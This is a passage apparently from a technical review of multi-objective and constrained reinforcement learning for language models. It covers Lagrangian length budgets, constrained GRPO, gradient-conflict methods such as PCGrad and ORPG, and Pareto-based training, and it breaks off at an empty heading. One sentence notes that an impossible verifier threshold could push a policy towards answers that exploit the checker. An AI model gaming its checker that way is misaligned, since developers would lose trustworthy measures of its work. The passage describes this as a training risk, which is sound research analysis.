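The Lagrangian itself implies a simpler cost, (L − B)/B, without the cut-off at zero, so an answer below the budget earns a bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the −B and leaves an ordinary linear length penalty. As long as λ is above zero, training pushes every answer to be shorter, including those already within the budget.

For example, suppose four wrong answers have 10, 500, 1,000 and 1,900 tokens, and the budget is 2,000. The linear cost gives them advantages of +1.21, +0.50, −0.21 and −1.50, so training strongly reinforces the 10-token answer. As with the fixed linear penalty described earlier, the size of λ doesn't affect these advantages. With the clipped cost, all four answers have the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to training.

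*LACONIC* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the linear cost and a 550-token budget. Average length dropped below 10 tokens, and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The policy later recovered, probably because λ fell once the answers were far below the budget, and the final model was about as good as one trained with the clipped cost. The damage lasted longer on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a maths model built on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. With a 1,500-token budget, the model trained with the linear cost ended at 47.4% accuracy and 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 tokens for the clipped cost.

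Clipping changes the problem, so the resulting policy may not be the best one within the budget. *LACONIC* proves that, in an idealised version of training, the loss in average reward is at most the budget B divided by the maximum length. The paper's own runs use a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, so the guarantee is very weak for them, allowing a loss of up to 0.5, or 50 points of accuracy.

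### How well the length constraint worked

The main experiment trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps. The figures below are averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| L1-Exact | 44.56% | 3,904 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 |
| Efficient-Reasoning, fixed penalty | 47.19% | 3,277 |
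| ThinkPrune, truncation limit tightened in stages | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 |

LACONIC shortened answers by 52% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. GRPO with the same 4,000-token cap and no length penalty achieved 62% of that reduction, so much of it would have happened anyway. But GRPO lost more accuracy than LACONIC. LACONIC's lead over ThinkPrune is modest, with accuracy 0.6 points higher and answers about 360 tokens shorter.

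The trained model exceeded its budget in these tests, averaging 3,976 tokens on AIME and 1,556 on MATH. The constraint applied to the average length over the training prompts, where no answer could exceed 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. Some of the variation in length is deliberate, because an average budget lets the policy use more tokens on hard problems and fewer on easy ones.

Does the multiplier need to move at all? With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the team compared it with three fixed values:

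| λ | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.05% | 1,643 |

The adaptive run was more accurate than all three fixed-value runs, and only the least accurate of them gave shorter answers. A fixed value between 0.01 and 0.05 would have to do far better than either of those two values to match the adaptive run.

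Li, Ma and colleagues found a less consistent benefit. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with a 4,000-token target, the adaptive multiplier reached 33.9% accuracy with 5,873 tokens, while a constant one reached 31.5% with 6,635. On a four-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token target, the two performed almost identically, at 70.1% and 69.9%, both with about 12,000 tokens. In the smaller model's run, the adaptive multiplier λ rose until about step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. By then the training answers averaged about 2,000 tokens, half the target, and a multiplier of zero removes the pressure to shorten answers without adding any to lengthen them.

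### Several constraints and their multipliers

The case for constraints gets stronger as the number of requirements grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while meeting three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven weights to choose from for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced a character that met both and still performed well, but with all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

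Earlier work proposed giving each requirement an indicator cost, which is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The average cost is then the rate at which the behaviour occurs, so the developer can state the limit as a percentage. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to GRPO. Each requirement has a target violation rate, such as 1%, and a multiplier that weights its cost and rises when the measured rate is above the target. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1, so no multiplier can grow without limit.

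If the program adds the reward and the penalties before normalising them, each component's effective weight depends on the standard deviation of the total, so changing one multiplier can change the effective weights of other components. For example, suppose that only two constraints vary on one prompt, equally and independently, and only the main reward varies on another. For simplicity, all the weights start at 1 instead of adding up to 1. The second constraint then has an effective weight of 0.71 on the first prompt, and the reward has an effective weight of 1 on the second. If the first constraint's multiplier rises to 3, the second constraint's effective weight drops to 0.32, although its own multiplier hasn't changed, while the reward's weight on the other prompt stays at 1. Within a single group, the shared divisor only rescales the update, so the distortion appears when the program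 combines groups.

A worse problem arises in groups where only one component varies. Normalisation then scales even a tiny multiplier up to full strength, as it does with a small format bonus, so the multiplier can only turn the constraint on or off.

Constrained GRPO avoids both problems by standardising each component separately, as MO-GRPO does, and applying the multipliers afterwards:

$$A=\lambda_R A_R-\sum_k\lambda_k A_{C_k}$$

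where λ_R is the weight on the main reward. Separate standardisation still magnifies rare failures. With a 1% violation rate, 85% of groups of 16 contain no violation at all, and nearly all the others contain just one, which gets an advantage of −3.87 before the multiplier is applied.

### Gridworld, driving and maths

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders of operation in a simple simulation. An agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid where a fifth of the squares were lava. Its battery drained at every step and recharged when it stood still. The agent was allowed to touch lava or run low on battery at most 1% of the time. They ran each version with five random seeds.

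When rewards were summed before being standardised, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards the permitted 1%, which left the agent freer to pursue the goal, and the results varied less between seeds. A test with fixed weights fits the on/off explanation, because a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum when rewards were summed first.

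In a driving simulation the same flaw had the opposite effect. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance never reached the 99% target. The car's progress kept improving for much of training, even though the weight on progress was close to zero. A possible explanation is that only progress varied in some groups, where any positive weight has full effect. Separate standardisation raised compliance on real scenes from 88.7% to 92.8%. Girgis and colleagues also tried multiplying the safety checks into the reward, so that one violation reduced it to zero. This lowered the overall driving score from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.612, whereas their constrained method raised it to 0.774.

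Girgis and colleagues reversed LACONIC's setup by making short answers the objective and correctness, format and whole-number answers the constraints. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They required 99% compliance on format and whole numbers, and set the correctness target according to the size of the model. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) also minimises length subject to a minimum level of performance.

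| Model (correctness target) | Method | Correct | Right format | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (75%) | GDPO | 62.9% | 95.3% | 297 |
| | Constrained, summed first | 64.0% | 93.4% | 247 |
| | Constrained, standardised separately | 71.2% | 95.3% | 293 |
| 3B (90%) | GDPO | 77.0% | 91.1% | 330 |
| | Constrained, summed first | 75.1% | 96.5% | 335 |
| | Constrained, standardised separately | 80.2% | 98.7% | 350 |
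| 7B (95%) | GDPO | 76.8% | 99.0% | 127 |
| | Constrained, summed first | 73.1% | 98.8% | 120 |
| | Constrained, standardised separately | 88.7% | 98.9% | 257 |

The evidence for constraints is clearest on the smallest model, where the separately standardised version was 8.3 points more accurate than GDPO at the same length. On the 7B model it was 11.9 points more accurate but used twice as many tokens, and GDPO might have achieved a similar result with a lower weight on length. A version of PPO with multipliers did slightly better on the 7B model (89.1%, with 328 tokens) but much worse on the smaller two.

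All the constrained models met their targets on the training problems. On the test problems, models trained on separately standardised rewards missed the correctness target by 4 to 10 points, and those trained on summed rewards missed it by 11 to 22. Girgis and colleagues call the change from training to test a small shift. Because a threshold met in training can be missed on new prompts, it is worth measuring there too.

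### Five constraints for database queries

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, trained models to turn questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the right result. Five constraints must each hold at least 95% of the time:

- The response has the required format.
- The query runs.
- The response exceeds a minimum length.
- The answer section makes up 25–75% of the response.
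- The query makes up at least 25% of the answer section.

The main baseline was SQL-R1, a model trained with a hand-designed reward. Where SQL-R1 has two figures, the first comes from Chen and colleagues' reproduction and the second from the original publication.

| Benchmark | SQL-R1, 3B | ConstrainedSQL, 3B | SQL-R1, 7B | ConstrainedSQL, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, development set | 79.3% / 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% / 84.5% | 85.2% |
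| Spider, test set | 79.7% / 78.9% | 81.3% | 83.2% / 86.1% | 86.7% |
| BIRD, development set | 51.3% / 54.6% | 55.0% | 60.9% / 63.1% | 61.9% |

ConstrainedSQL did better in every comparison except the one with the published 7B result on BIRD. It used only 5,000 training examples, which is encouraging where data are scarce. But the two systems also reward different things, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the multipliers. A run with the same six checks and fixed weights would show how much they contributed.

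Chen and colleagues also bound the duality gap, which is the difference between the value of the best policy that meets the constraints and the value obtained by solving the Lagrangian problem with the best possible multipliers. The gap is small if the network can closely imitate every policy, and zero if it can do so exactly. The bound gets looser as the multipliers get larger. The theorem also requires that some policy meet every constraint by some margin. As with weighted sums, a gap may remain if the network cannot represent mixtures of policies. The theorem does not show that training will find the best policy or multipliers.

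### An average can hide many violations

If half of a policy's answers have 500 tokens and half have 3,500, the average is 2,000. LACONIC's multiplier would stop rising, although half of the answers are far over the budget. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the equivalent problem in safety training "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a harm score above zero is unsafe, and two responses score −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy passes even though the second response is unsafe.

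They also showed this in training, using learned models to score harm. The starting language model already had an acceptable average score, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not improve safety further. Counting only the harmful part of each score, max(C, 0), reduced the number of unsafe responses because very safe answers could no longer offset dangerous ones.

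LACONIC clips the cost in the policy's reward in the same way, but updates its multiplier using the average unclipped cost. If it used the clipped cost with a target of zero, the multiplier could never fall, because that cost is never negative. A single overlong answer per batch would keep pushing it up. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes constraints on each response as brittle for a similar reason and enforces safety on average instead.

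Indicator costs are a sensible compromise. A developer can require that at most 5% of answers exceed 2,000 tokens, and very short answers won't compensate for violations. But if 95% of answers meet each of five requirements, only 75% are guaranteed to meet all five. A developer who cares about meeting all five together can instead define one indicator for failing any of them, though it gives less information about which requirement failed.

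Measured rates also come from a limited number of samples, so a policy can appear to meet a constraint by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by guaranteeing that the trained model satisfies the constraint with a chosen probability.

### Why multipliers can oscillate

The policies from the section on weighted sums show how a multiplier can go back and forth. Policy A is correct 90% of the time and short enough 10% of the time, and policy C is the reverse. Suppose the developer wants the highest accuracy with at least half of the answers short enough. The Lagrangian is then

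$$\text{correct}+\lambda\,(\text{short}-0.5)$$

When λ is below 1, A has the higher value but violates the constraint, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, C has the higher value. C is short enough 90% of the time, so λ falls again. If each policy update reaches the best policy for the current λ, training alternates between A and C forever. Averaged over time, the policies are correct half the time and short enough half the time, which is the best available result. But the developer deploys the last model, which is either A or C.

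Much of the theory of primal-dual training covers only this average over time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that a large model's parameters cannot usefully be averaged this way. Smaller updates do not always make training converge either. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, discuss a simple case in which one side changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The balance point is x = y = 0. With a step size of α, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + α²), which exceeds 1 for any positive α. At α = 0.1, the pair is 64% further away after 100 steps.

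Their remedy is to anticipate the next change by updating the multiplier with twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, the update uses 0.1, which slows the multiplier's growth before it overshoots. They prove that if the method also anticipates changes in the policy, the last policy converges to the optimum when every policy is available, and to somewhere near it for a network with approximate updates. In a toy problem with two possible answers, the standard method kept oscillating while theirs converged. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model with learned reward and safety models, and their method ended with better safety than the standard one. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the test shows that their method can reduce instability but doesn't measure how often instability occurs.

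An older remedy, PID control, comes from control engineering. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the ordinary multiplier accumulates past violations, and PID control adds terms for the current violation and its rate of change. These terms reduce overshoot but give the developer more settings to choose. *LOCU* (2026) reports that ordinary primal-dual training is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and the relative step sizes, and that PID versions are sensitive to their coefficients.

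*LACONIC*'s stable runs with one length budget seem to contradict this, but they are weak evidence about several constraints that conflict. Changing the step size from 0.001 to 0.01 moved accuracy by only 0.7 points and average length by fewer than 70 tokens, but both steps are small and the policy could easily meet the single constraint. *LACONIC* also proves that its multiplier converges, but only if the policy update is exact and average length responds gradually to λ. The theorem does not apply to the example with A and C, where the response jumps at λ = 1.

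### Thresholds that no policy can meet

If a constraint is impossible to satisfy, its multiplier keeps rising. Roy and colleagues warn that even a constraint that is slow to learn can produce a very large multiplier and destabilise training. Making the weights add up to 1 limits the size of the updates, but the constraints can then end up with almost all the weight, leaving little for the main task. They solve this by making success at the main task a constraint as well.

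For the same reason, Girgis and colleagues set lower correctness targets for smaller models. They acknowledge that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on the others, and suggest tightening the thresholds gradually during training.

Verifier errors can make a reasonable threshold impossible to meet. If a maths checker rejects 10% of correct answers, even a perfect policy would pass only 90% of the time. A constraint requiring a 95% pass rate would then keep raising the multiplier, which might push the policy towards answers that exploit the checker. A developer working in a new language should measure how often the checker rejects correct answers before setting the threshold.

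Someone still has to choose the limits. "At most 5% of answers may be too long" is easier to discuss than "length has a weight of 0.3", but it is also a value judgement. In LACONIC's experiments on DeepScaleR-1.5B, lowering the budget from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 cut the average answer from 2,462 tokens to 1,643 and accuracy from 50.3% to 47.1%. The multiplier set the weight of the length penalty for each budget, but the developer still had to decide whether saving 819 tokens per answer justified losing 3.2 points of accuracy.

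## Can conflicting gradients be reconciled directly?

Weights, gates and multipliers set how much each reward counts before the program computes a gradient. A program can instead compute a separate gradient for each reward and base the parameter update on how they compare.

A reward's gradient has one number per parameter and gives the direction of change that raises that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90°, because a small step along one then lowers the other reward. If the angle is less than 90°, a small step along either gradient raises both rewards. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle, which is negative when the gradients conflict.

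Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) for correctness and g₂ = (−1, 1) for brevity. The angle between them is 135° (cosine −0.71). A small step changes each reward in proportion to the dot product of the step and that reward's gradient. The sum of the gradients is (0, 1), and its dot product with g₁ is zero, so a small step in that direction shortens answers without improving correctness.

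A method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$\tilde g_1=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2\qquad\qquad \tilde g_2=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1$$

The adjusted gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.5, 1.5). A developer who cares more about correctness can leave the correctness gradient unchanged and adjust only the brevity gradient, which gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) instead finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients.

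| Rule | Weights on g₁ and g₂ | Update | Gain in correctness | Gain in brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 and 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| PCGrad | 2 and 1.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Projection that protects correctness | 2 and 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| MGDA | 0.6 and 0.4 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

As the second column shows, each of these rules is a weighted sum whose weights the program recalculates at every step. PCGrad's update is 58% longer than the plain sum, so its gain in correctness is not as free of tradeoffs as it seems. For a step of a given length, no direction raises the total of the two rewards faster than the plain sum does. Protecting correctness also leaves brevity unchanged here, and it would make answers longer if the brevity gradient were (−1, 0.5).

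Conflict alone does not mean that a plain sum does harm. Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, give the condition, which for two rewards is that the sum lowers the first if

$$g_1\cdot g_2<-\lVert g_1\rVert^2$$

At a cosine of −0.71, correctness falls only if the other gradient is more than 1.41 times as long as g₁. The brevity gradient in the example is exactly that long, so correctness neither rose nor fell. Only the reward with the shorter gradient can fall, so a large difference in length matters as much as the angle.

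### What multi-task learning found

These methods come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) applied MGDA, which Désidéri had published in 2012, to deep networks. MGDA guarantees that the shortest weighted average of the tasks' gradients either gives a direction that improves every task or is zero. If it is zero, no such direction exists, and the point is called Pareto stationary.

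Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). They agreed that conflicting gradients are not harmful in themselves and blamed three conditions occurring together: the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the slope changes quickly along the step. The optimizer then overestimates the improvement on the dominant task and underestimates the harm to the other. They reported improvements of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. But PCGrad can stop too early. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), their sum still moves towards a higher total, but PCGrad's two projections are both zero.

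Two studies in 2022 questioned whether specialised methods for reconciling gradients were needed. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared several of these methods with minimising an unweighted sum of the task losses. When they trained with the sum and used the usual protections against overfitting and instability, no specialised method consistently did better, in supervised or reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the specialised methods had helped mainly by reducing overfitting.

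Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, attributed the reported gains of specialised methods to poorly tuned baselines. They trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese, and every specialised method reached a point on the Pareto front already found with fixed weights. The weights that PCGrad and MGDA computed hardly changed during most runs, so these methods behaved much like fixed weights. When Romanian, with far less data, replaced Chinese, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best model for both languages, and the specialised methods did significantly worse. Computing a gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained with a plain weighted sum, ran at about the same speed and improved both translations.

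The two studies do not quite agree, since Kurin and colleagues defend equal weights and Xin and colleagues defend tuned ones. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the difference can matter. On a street-scene benchmark with three tasks, equal weights did 10.6% worse on average than a separate network for each task, while the best of 20 sets of weights did 1.4% better. Good weights tended to make the tasks' gradients similar in length. The angle between gradients was a much less useful guide to good weights, because changing a task's weight rescales its gradient without changing its direction.

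However, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proved that a weighted sum cannot reach every trade-off when the network is too small for its tasks, the finite-network problem described earlier. This is a reason to consider alternatives to weighted sums, but it doesn't show that PCGrad or MGDA would find a better model.

The debate is still open. In their November 2026 paper, Khosrowshahli and colleagues found gains that depended heavily on the method and on how they divided up the objective. One method improved an image model with five objectives but worsened a similar model with three. In long-tailed image classification, most of the benefit came from giving every class equal weight, which a plain sum can do. Their most encouraging result for this subject came from a reinforcement-learning task with three rewards for modifying molecules. Multi-objective training raised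 the share of molecules that met all three criteria from 23.5% to 54.1%. Running time rose by between 2% and 64%. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that Muon, a general-purpose optimiser, handles several tasks well without special treatment of conflicts.

Conflict can also be a sign that training has gone as far as it can. At a Pareto stationary point with two rewards, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one is zero. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* measured a sharp rise in conflict when its agents reached the Pareto front. From there, someone has to choose between the objectives, however the gradients are combined.

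### GAPO and PAMA

Language models make separate gradients expensive, because each is as large as the model. Two methods from 2025 economise in different ways.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts MGDA, which favours whichever objective has the smallest gradient, often one with little left to gain. GAPO divides each gradient by its length or its squared length before looking for the shortest average. To save memory, it uses only the gradients of the network's last layer, so the guarantee of improving every objective no longer covers the whole model. On one dataset, GAPO's helpfulness and harmlessness scores averaged 7.70, compared with 6.64 for MGDA.

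*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids separate gradients. Its method, PAMA, sets negative advantages to zero and computes the weights from the resulting advantages. For a single answer, the formula returns the smallest of these, so an answer with advantages of +1 and +0.4 counts as +0.4, and one with +1 and −1 counts as zero. This takes little compute, but training never penalizes a bad answer, and an answer that is good on one objective and bad on another has no effect on the policy.

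Neither paper tested its method with a verifier for correctness, which is the most important test here. GAPO's scores came from learned reward and cost models, while PAMA's came from learned classifiers for qualities such as humour and a computed reward for longer text.

### How ORPG combines two gradients

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained on verifiable rewards in *ORPG*. Their method, Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient, clips each reward's objective separately, whereas GDPO adds the separate advantages and then clips the total. Suppose a token's probability has risen by 30%, just past ORPG's upper limit of 28%, and its advantages are +1 for correctness and −0.5 for length. Their sum is positive, so clipping the total removes the token's gradient. Separate clipping removes only the correctness part, so the length part still pushes the probability down.

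The program then computes a full gradient for each reward and checks the angle. If the gradients are compatible, PCGrad would simply add them, but ORPG also reduces the difference between their lengths. Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths, u₁ and u₂ the directions (as vectors of length 1), and c the cosine. ORPG mixes the plain sum s with a more balanced vector b:

$$z=(1-\lambda c)\,s+\lambda c\,b,\qquad b\ \propto\ \sqrt{n_1}\,u_1+\sqrt{n_2}\,u_2$$

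It scales b to the length of s before mixing, then rescales the result to that same length. The default λ of 0.25 makes the adjustment mild. If the lengths are 4 and 1 and the cosine is 0.6, the ratio between the two contributions falls from 4 to about 3.5, and the update turns by about one degree.

When gradients conflict, ORPG's rule depends on the task. It uses PCGrad for objectives of equal standing, such as helpfulness and safety. For maths, it protects correctness, as in the update of (1, 1) above. This protection applies to the gradient, so the optimiser can still change the direction of the step afterwards.

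ORPG's maths version also changes the advantages. Correctness gets the usual GRPO advantage, but the length advantage compares only correct answers. If four answers in a group of eight are correct and three of them are within the length limit, those three get +0.25 for length and the fourth gets −0.75. Wrong answers get zero for length, so this works much like a gated reward.

### The maths experiment

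Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with eight rollouts per problem. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They tested it on five maths benchmarks with a maximum of 8,192 tokens and averaged the results over three training runs. They also cut the same answers off at 4,096 and 2,048 tokens and marked them again.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy when cut at 4,096 | Accuracy when cut at 2,048 |
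|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.5% | 3,165 | 53.7% | 43.8% |
| GRPO on the sum | 60.7% | 1,568 | 60.4% | 51.1% |
| GDPO | 59.4% | 1,392 | 59.0% | 51.9% |
| GD²PO | 60.3% | 1,456 | 59.8% | 52.3% |
| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 | 59.0% | 47.0% |

ORPG dominates the untrained model, with slightly higher accuracy and answers 19% shorter. It does not dominate the trained baselines, which lost five or six points of accuracy compared with the untrained model but gave answers about 1,000 tokens shorter than ORPG's. On AIME, ORPG's answers averaged 4,613 tokens, more than the limit it was trained to stay within. GRPO is the better choice for a developer who has to stop every answer at 4,096 tokens, because its answers are then both more accurate and shorter than ORPG's.

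The baselines used the same two rewards but each computed advantages in its own way, so the table does not isolate the effect of reconciling gradients. A second comparison isolates this effect by using ORPG's advantages and separate clipping in all four versions.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ORPG | 66.66% | 2,554 | 0.523 |
| Projection only | 66.15% | 2,448 | 0.527 |
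| Rebalancing only | 65.46% | 2,457 | 0.520 |
| Plain sum of the two gradients | 66.04% | 2,400 | 0.524 |

Simply adding the gradients gave 66.04% accuracy, a gain over GRPO 90% as large as ORPG's. Most of that gain probably comes from applying the length signal only to correct answers, since gating the length reward also raised accuracy and lengthened answers in the GDPO experiments.

Reconciliation added the remaining 0.6 points and 155 tokens. Even that gain is doubtful. With projection, accuracy was 66.15% at λ = 0, 65.43% at 0.125, 66.66% at 0.25 and 65.52% at 0.5. A real effect of rebalancing probably wouldn't fall, rise and fall again as λ increased, and two of the three non-zero settings did worse than the plain sum. Fang and colleagues report how often gradients conflicted for helpfulness and safety, where a plain sum met no conflicts in 100 steps, but not for maths, so it is unknown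 how often the rule that protects correctness was applied there.

### A hypervolume from truncated answers

ORPG also had the highest hypervolume of the methods in the main comparison, at 0.523, compared with 0.513 for GD²PO and 0.493 for the untrained model. Here it describes one model instead of a set, and Fang and colleagues cut that model's answers at three lengths to get three points. They turned average length into an efficiency score, 1 − length/8,192, and measured the area that the three points cover together. One test of the untrained model on AIME shows the calculation:

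| Cut-off | Accuracy | Average length | Efficiency | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 57.5% | 5,761 | 0.297 | 0.171 |
| 4,096 | 33.3% | 3,571 | 0.564 | 0.089 |
| 2,048 | 18.3% | 1,971 | 0.759 | 0.036 |

More than 40% of the 0.296 total comes from answers that the program cut short. These answers rarely contain a usable result unless the model had already finished, so the extra points mostly reflect how many problems the model solves quickly.

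The ranking depends on the extra points. When only the uncut answers and the averages over the five benchmarks are used, ORPG covers 0.46, while each of the three trained baselines covers between 0.49 and 0.50. ORPG gains more from the added points because its answers vary more in length. The measure is reasonable for a service that imposes different limits on the same model, but it does not show that ORPG offers a better set of trade-offs.

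### What separate gradients cost

Reconciling two gradients takes little computation, since it needs only their lengths and dot product, plus one pass over the parameters to combine them. Most of the computation and memory goes to producing and storing a full gradient for each reward. For a model with four billion parameters, a second gradient takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) also found that memory was the main bottleneck for gradient-based methods.

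ORPG's maths run took 21.9 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or about 175 GPU-hours. Updating the policy took 474 of the 789 seconds in an average step, more than twice as long as generating the answers. Fang and colleagues give no matching time for GRPO, so ORPG's overhead relative to it is uncertain. In the timings described earlier, however, choosing reward weights from separate gradients more than doubled the time per step.

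A developer can get most of ORPG's result with a single gradient per update. Before clipping, the gradient of a sum of advantages equals the sum of their separate gradients. Adding ORPG's two advantages for each answer and running ordinary GRPO on the total should therefore come close to the plain-sum version, which scored 66.04%. This would omit only the separate clipping, and nobody has yet measured how much that contributes.

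## Can training use Pareto comparisons, or produce a whole range of trade-offs?

Reconciling gradients still produces a weighted sum. Pareto dominance allows some comparisons without weights. If one answer passes every check that another passes and at least one more, it is better however the checks are weighted, and a model can be trained on such pairs alone. A developer who does not know the weights can also train for many trade-offs and pick one later.

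### Learning only from dominance

Suppose three programs each face three tests. Program 1 passes the first two (110), program 2 passes only the third (001) and program 3 passes only the first (100). Program 1 dominates program 3. Program 2 doesn't dominate either of the others, and neither dominates it, because in each pair, each program passes a test that the other fails.

The all-pass reward gives all three programs zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. The pass-rate reward gives them 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training then makes program 2 less likely, although it is the only one that passes the third test.

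Yamashita and colleagues designed Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO) to use the one clear comparison and leave the others open. It gives each answer a score,

$$s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

which is zero at the start of training and rises as the policy makes the answer more probable than the reference model does. The Plackett–Luce model then turns the scores into probabilities for complete rankings. It fills a ranking from the top, and at each place it picks one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to $e^{s}$.

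Three programs have six possible rankings, and three of these put program 1 above program 3: 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. Their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}$$

Program 2's score cancels out. When all the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and the update pushes program 1 up and program 3 down by equal amounts. The update does not directly push program 2, but program 2's probability can still shift because all the answers share the same network.

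For a whole group, the loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of every ranking that agrees with the dominance relations:

$$\ell=-\log\sum_{\sigma\ \text{consistent}}P(\sigma)$$

With a single comparison, this is the loss used in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the section on reward models, with s in place of the reward model's score.

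The two losses differ when comparisons overlap. If one answer is correct, two are wrong, and all three have equal scores, the correct answer comes first in a third of all rankings, so POLPO starts from a probability of 1/3. Adding two separate DPO losses treats the comparisons as independent and starts from 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A group of 16 answers has about 21 trillion rankings. The program avoids listing them by working through the 65,536 subsets of the answers. In the coding experiments, computing this loss instead of GRPO's added less than 0.1% to the training time.

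### A puzzle with two solutions in five million

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on a version of FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise. The program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. The policy was a small set of probability tables, not a language model. It filled in three branches, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. Two of the roughly 5.5 million possible programs are correct. Each whole number from 1 to 60 was a separate test.

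POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program in all five training seeds, after an average of about 96,500 sampled programs. Training with the pass-rate reward reached that threshold in three of the five seeds. Training with the all-pass reward never reached it in 512,000 sampled programs, which is unsurprising because an untrained policy would write a correct program only about once in 2.8 million attempts.

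The pass-rate reward did worst when the divisors were 3 and 11, succeeding in one seed out of five. After 153,600 programs, training with it had produced a mean pass rate of 98%, but only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the only number up to 60 that is a multiple of both. A program that checks for multiples of 3 and then of 11 passes 59 of the 60 tests but returns "Fizz" for 33. To fix this, it has to check for 33 first. A program that checks for 33 and 11 but not yet for 3 does so, but passes only 41 tests. The first program therefore gets a much higher pass-rate reward. Neither program dominates the other, so POLPO does not penalise the second for its lower total. POLPO again succeeded in all five seeds.

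POLPO's advantage over the all-pass reward shrinks when correct programs are easier to find. When divisors only go up to 15, about one random program in 37,000 is correct. In this setting, the all-pass reward succeeded in every seed after an average of 131,000 programs, compared with 82,000 for POLPO.

### Results on code and instructions

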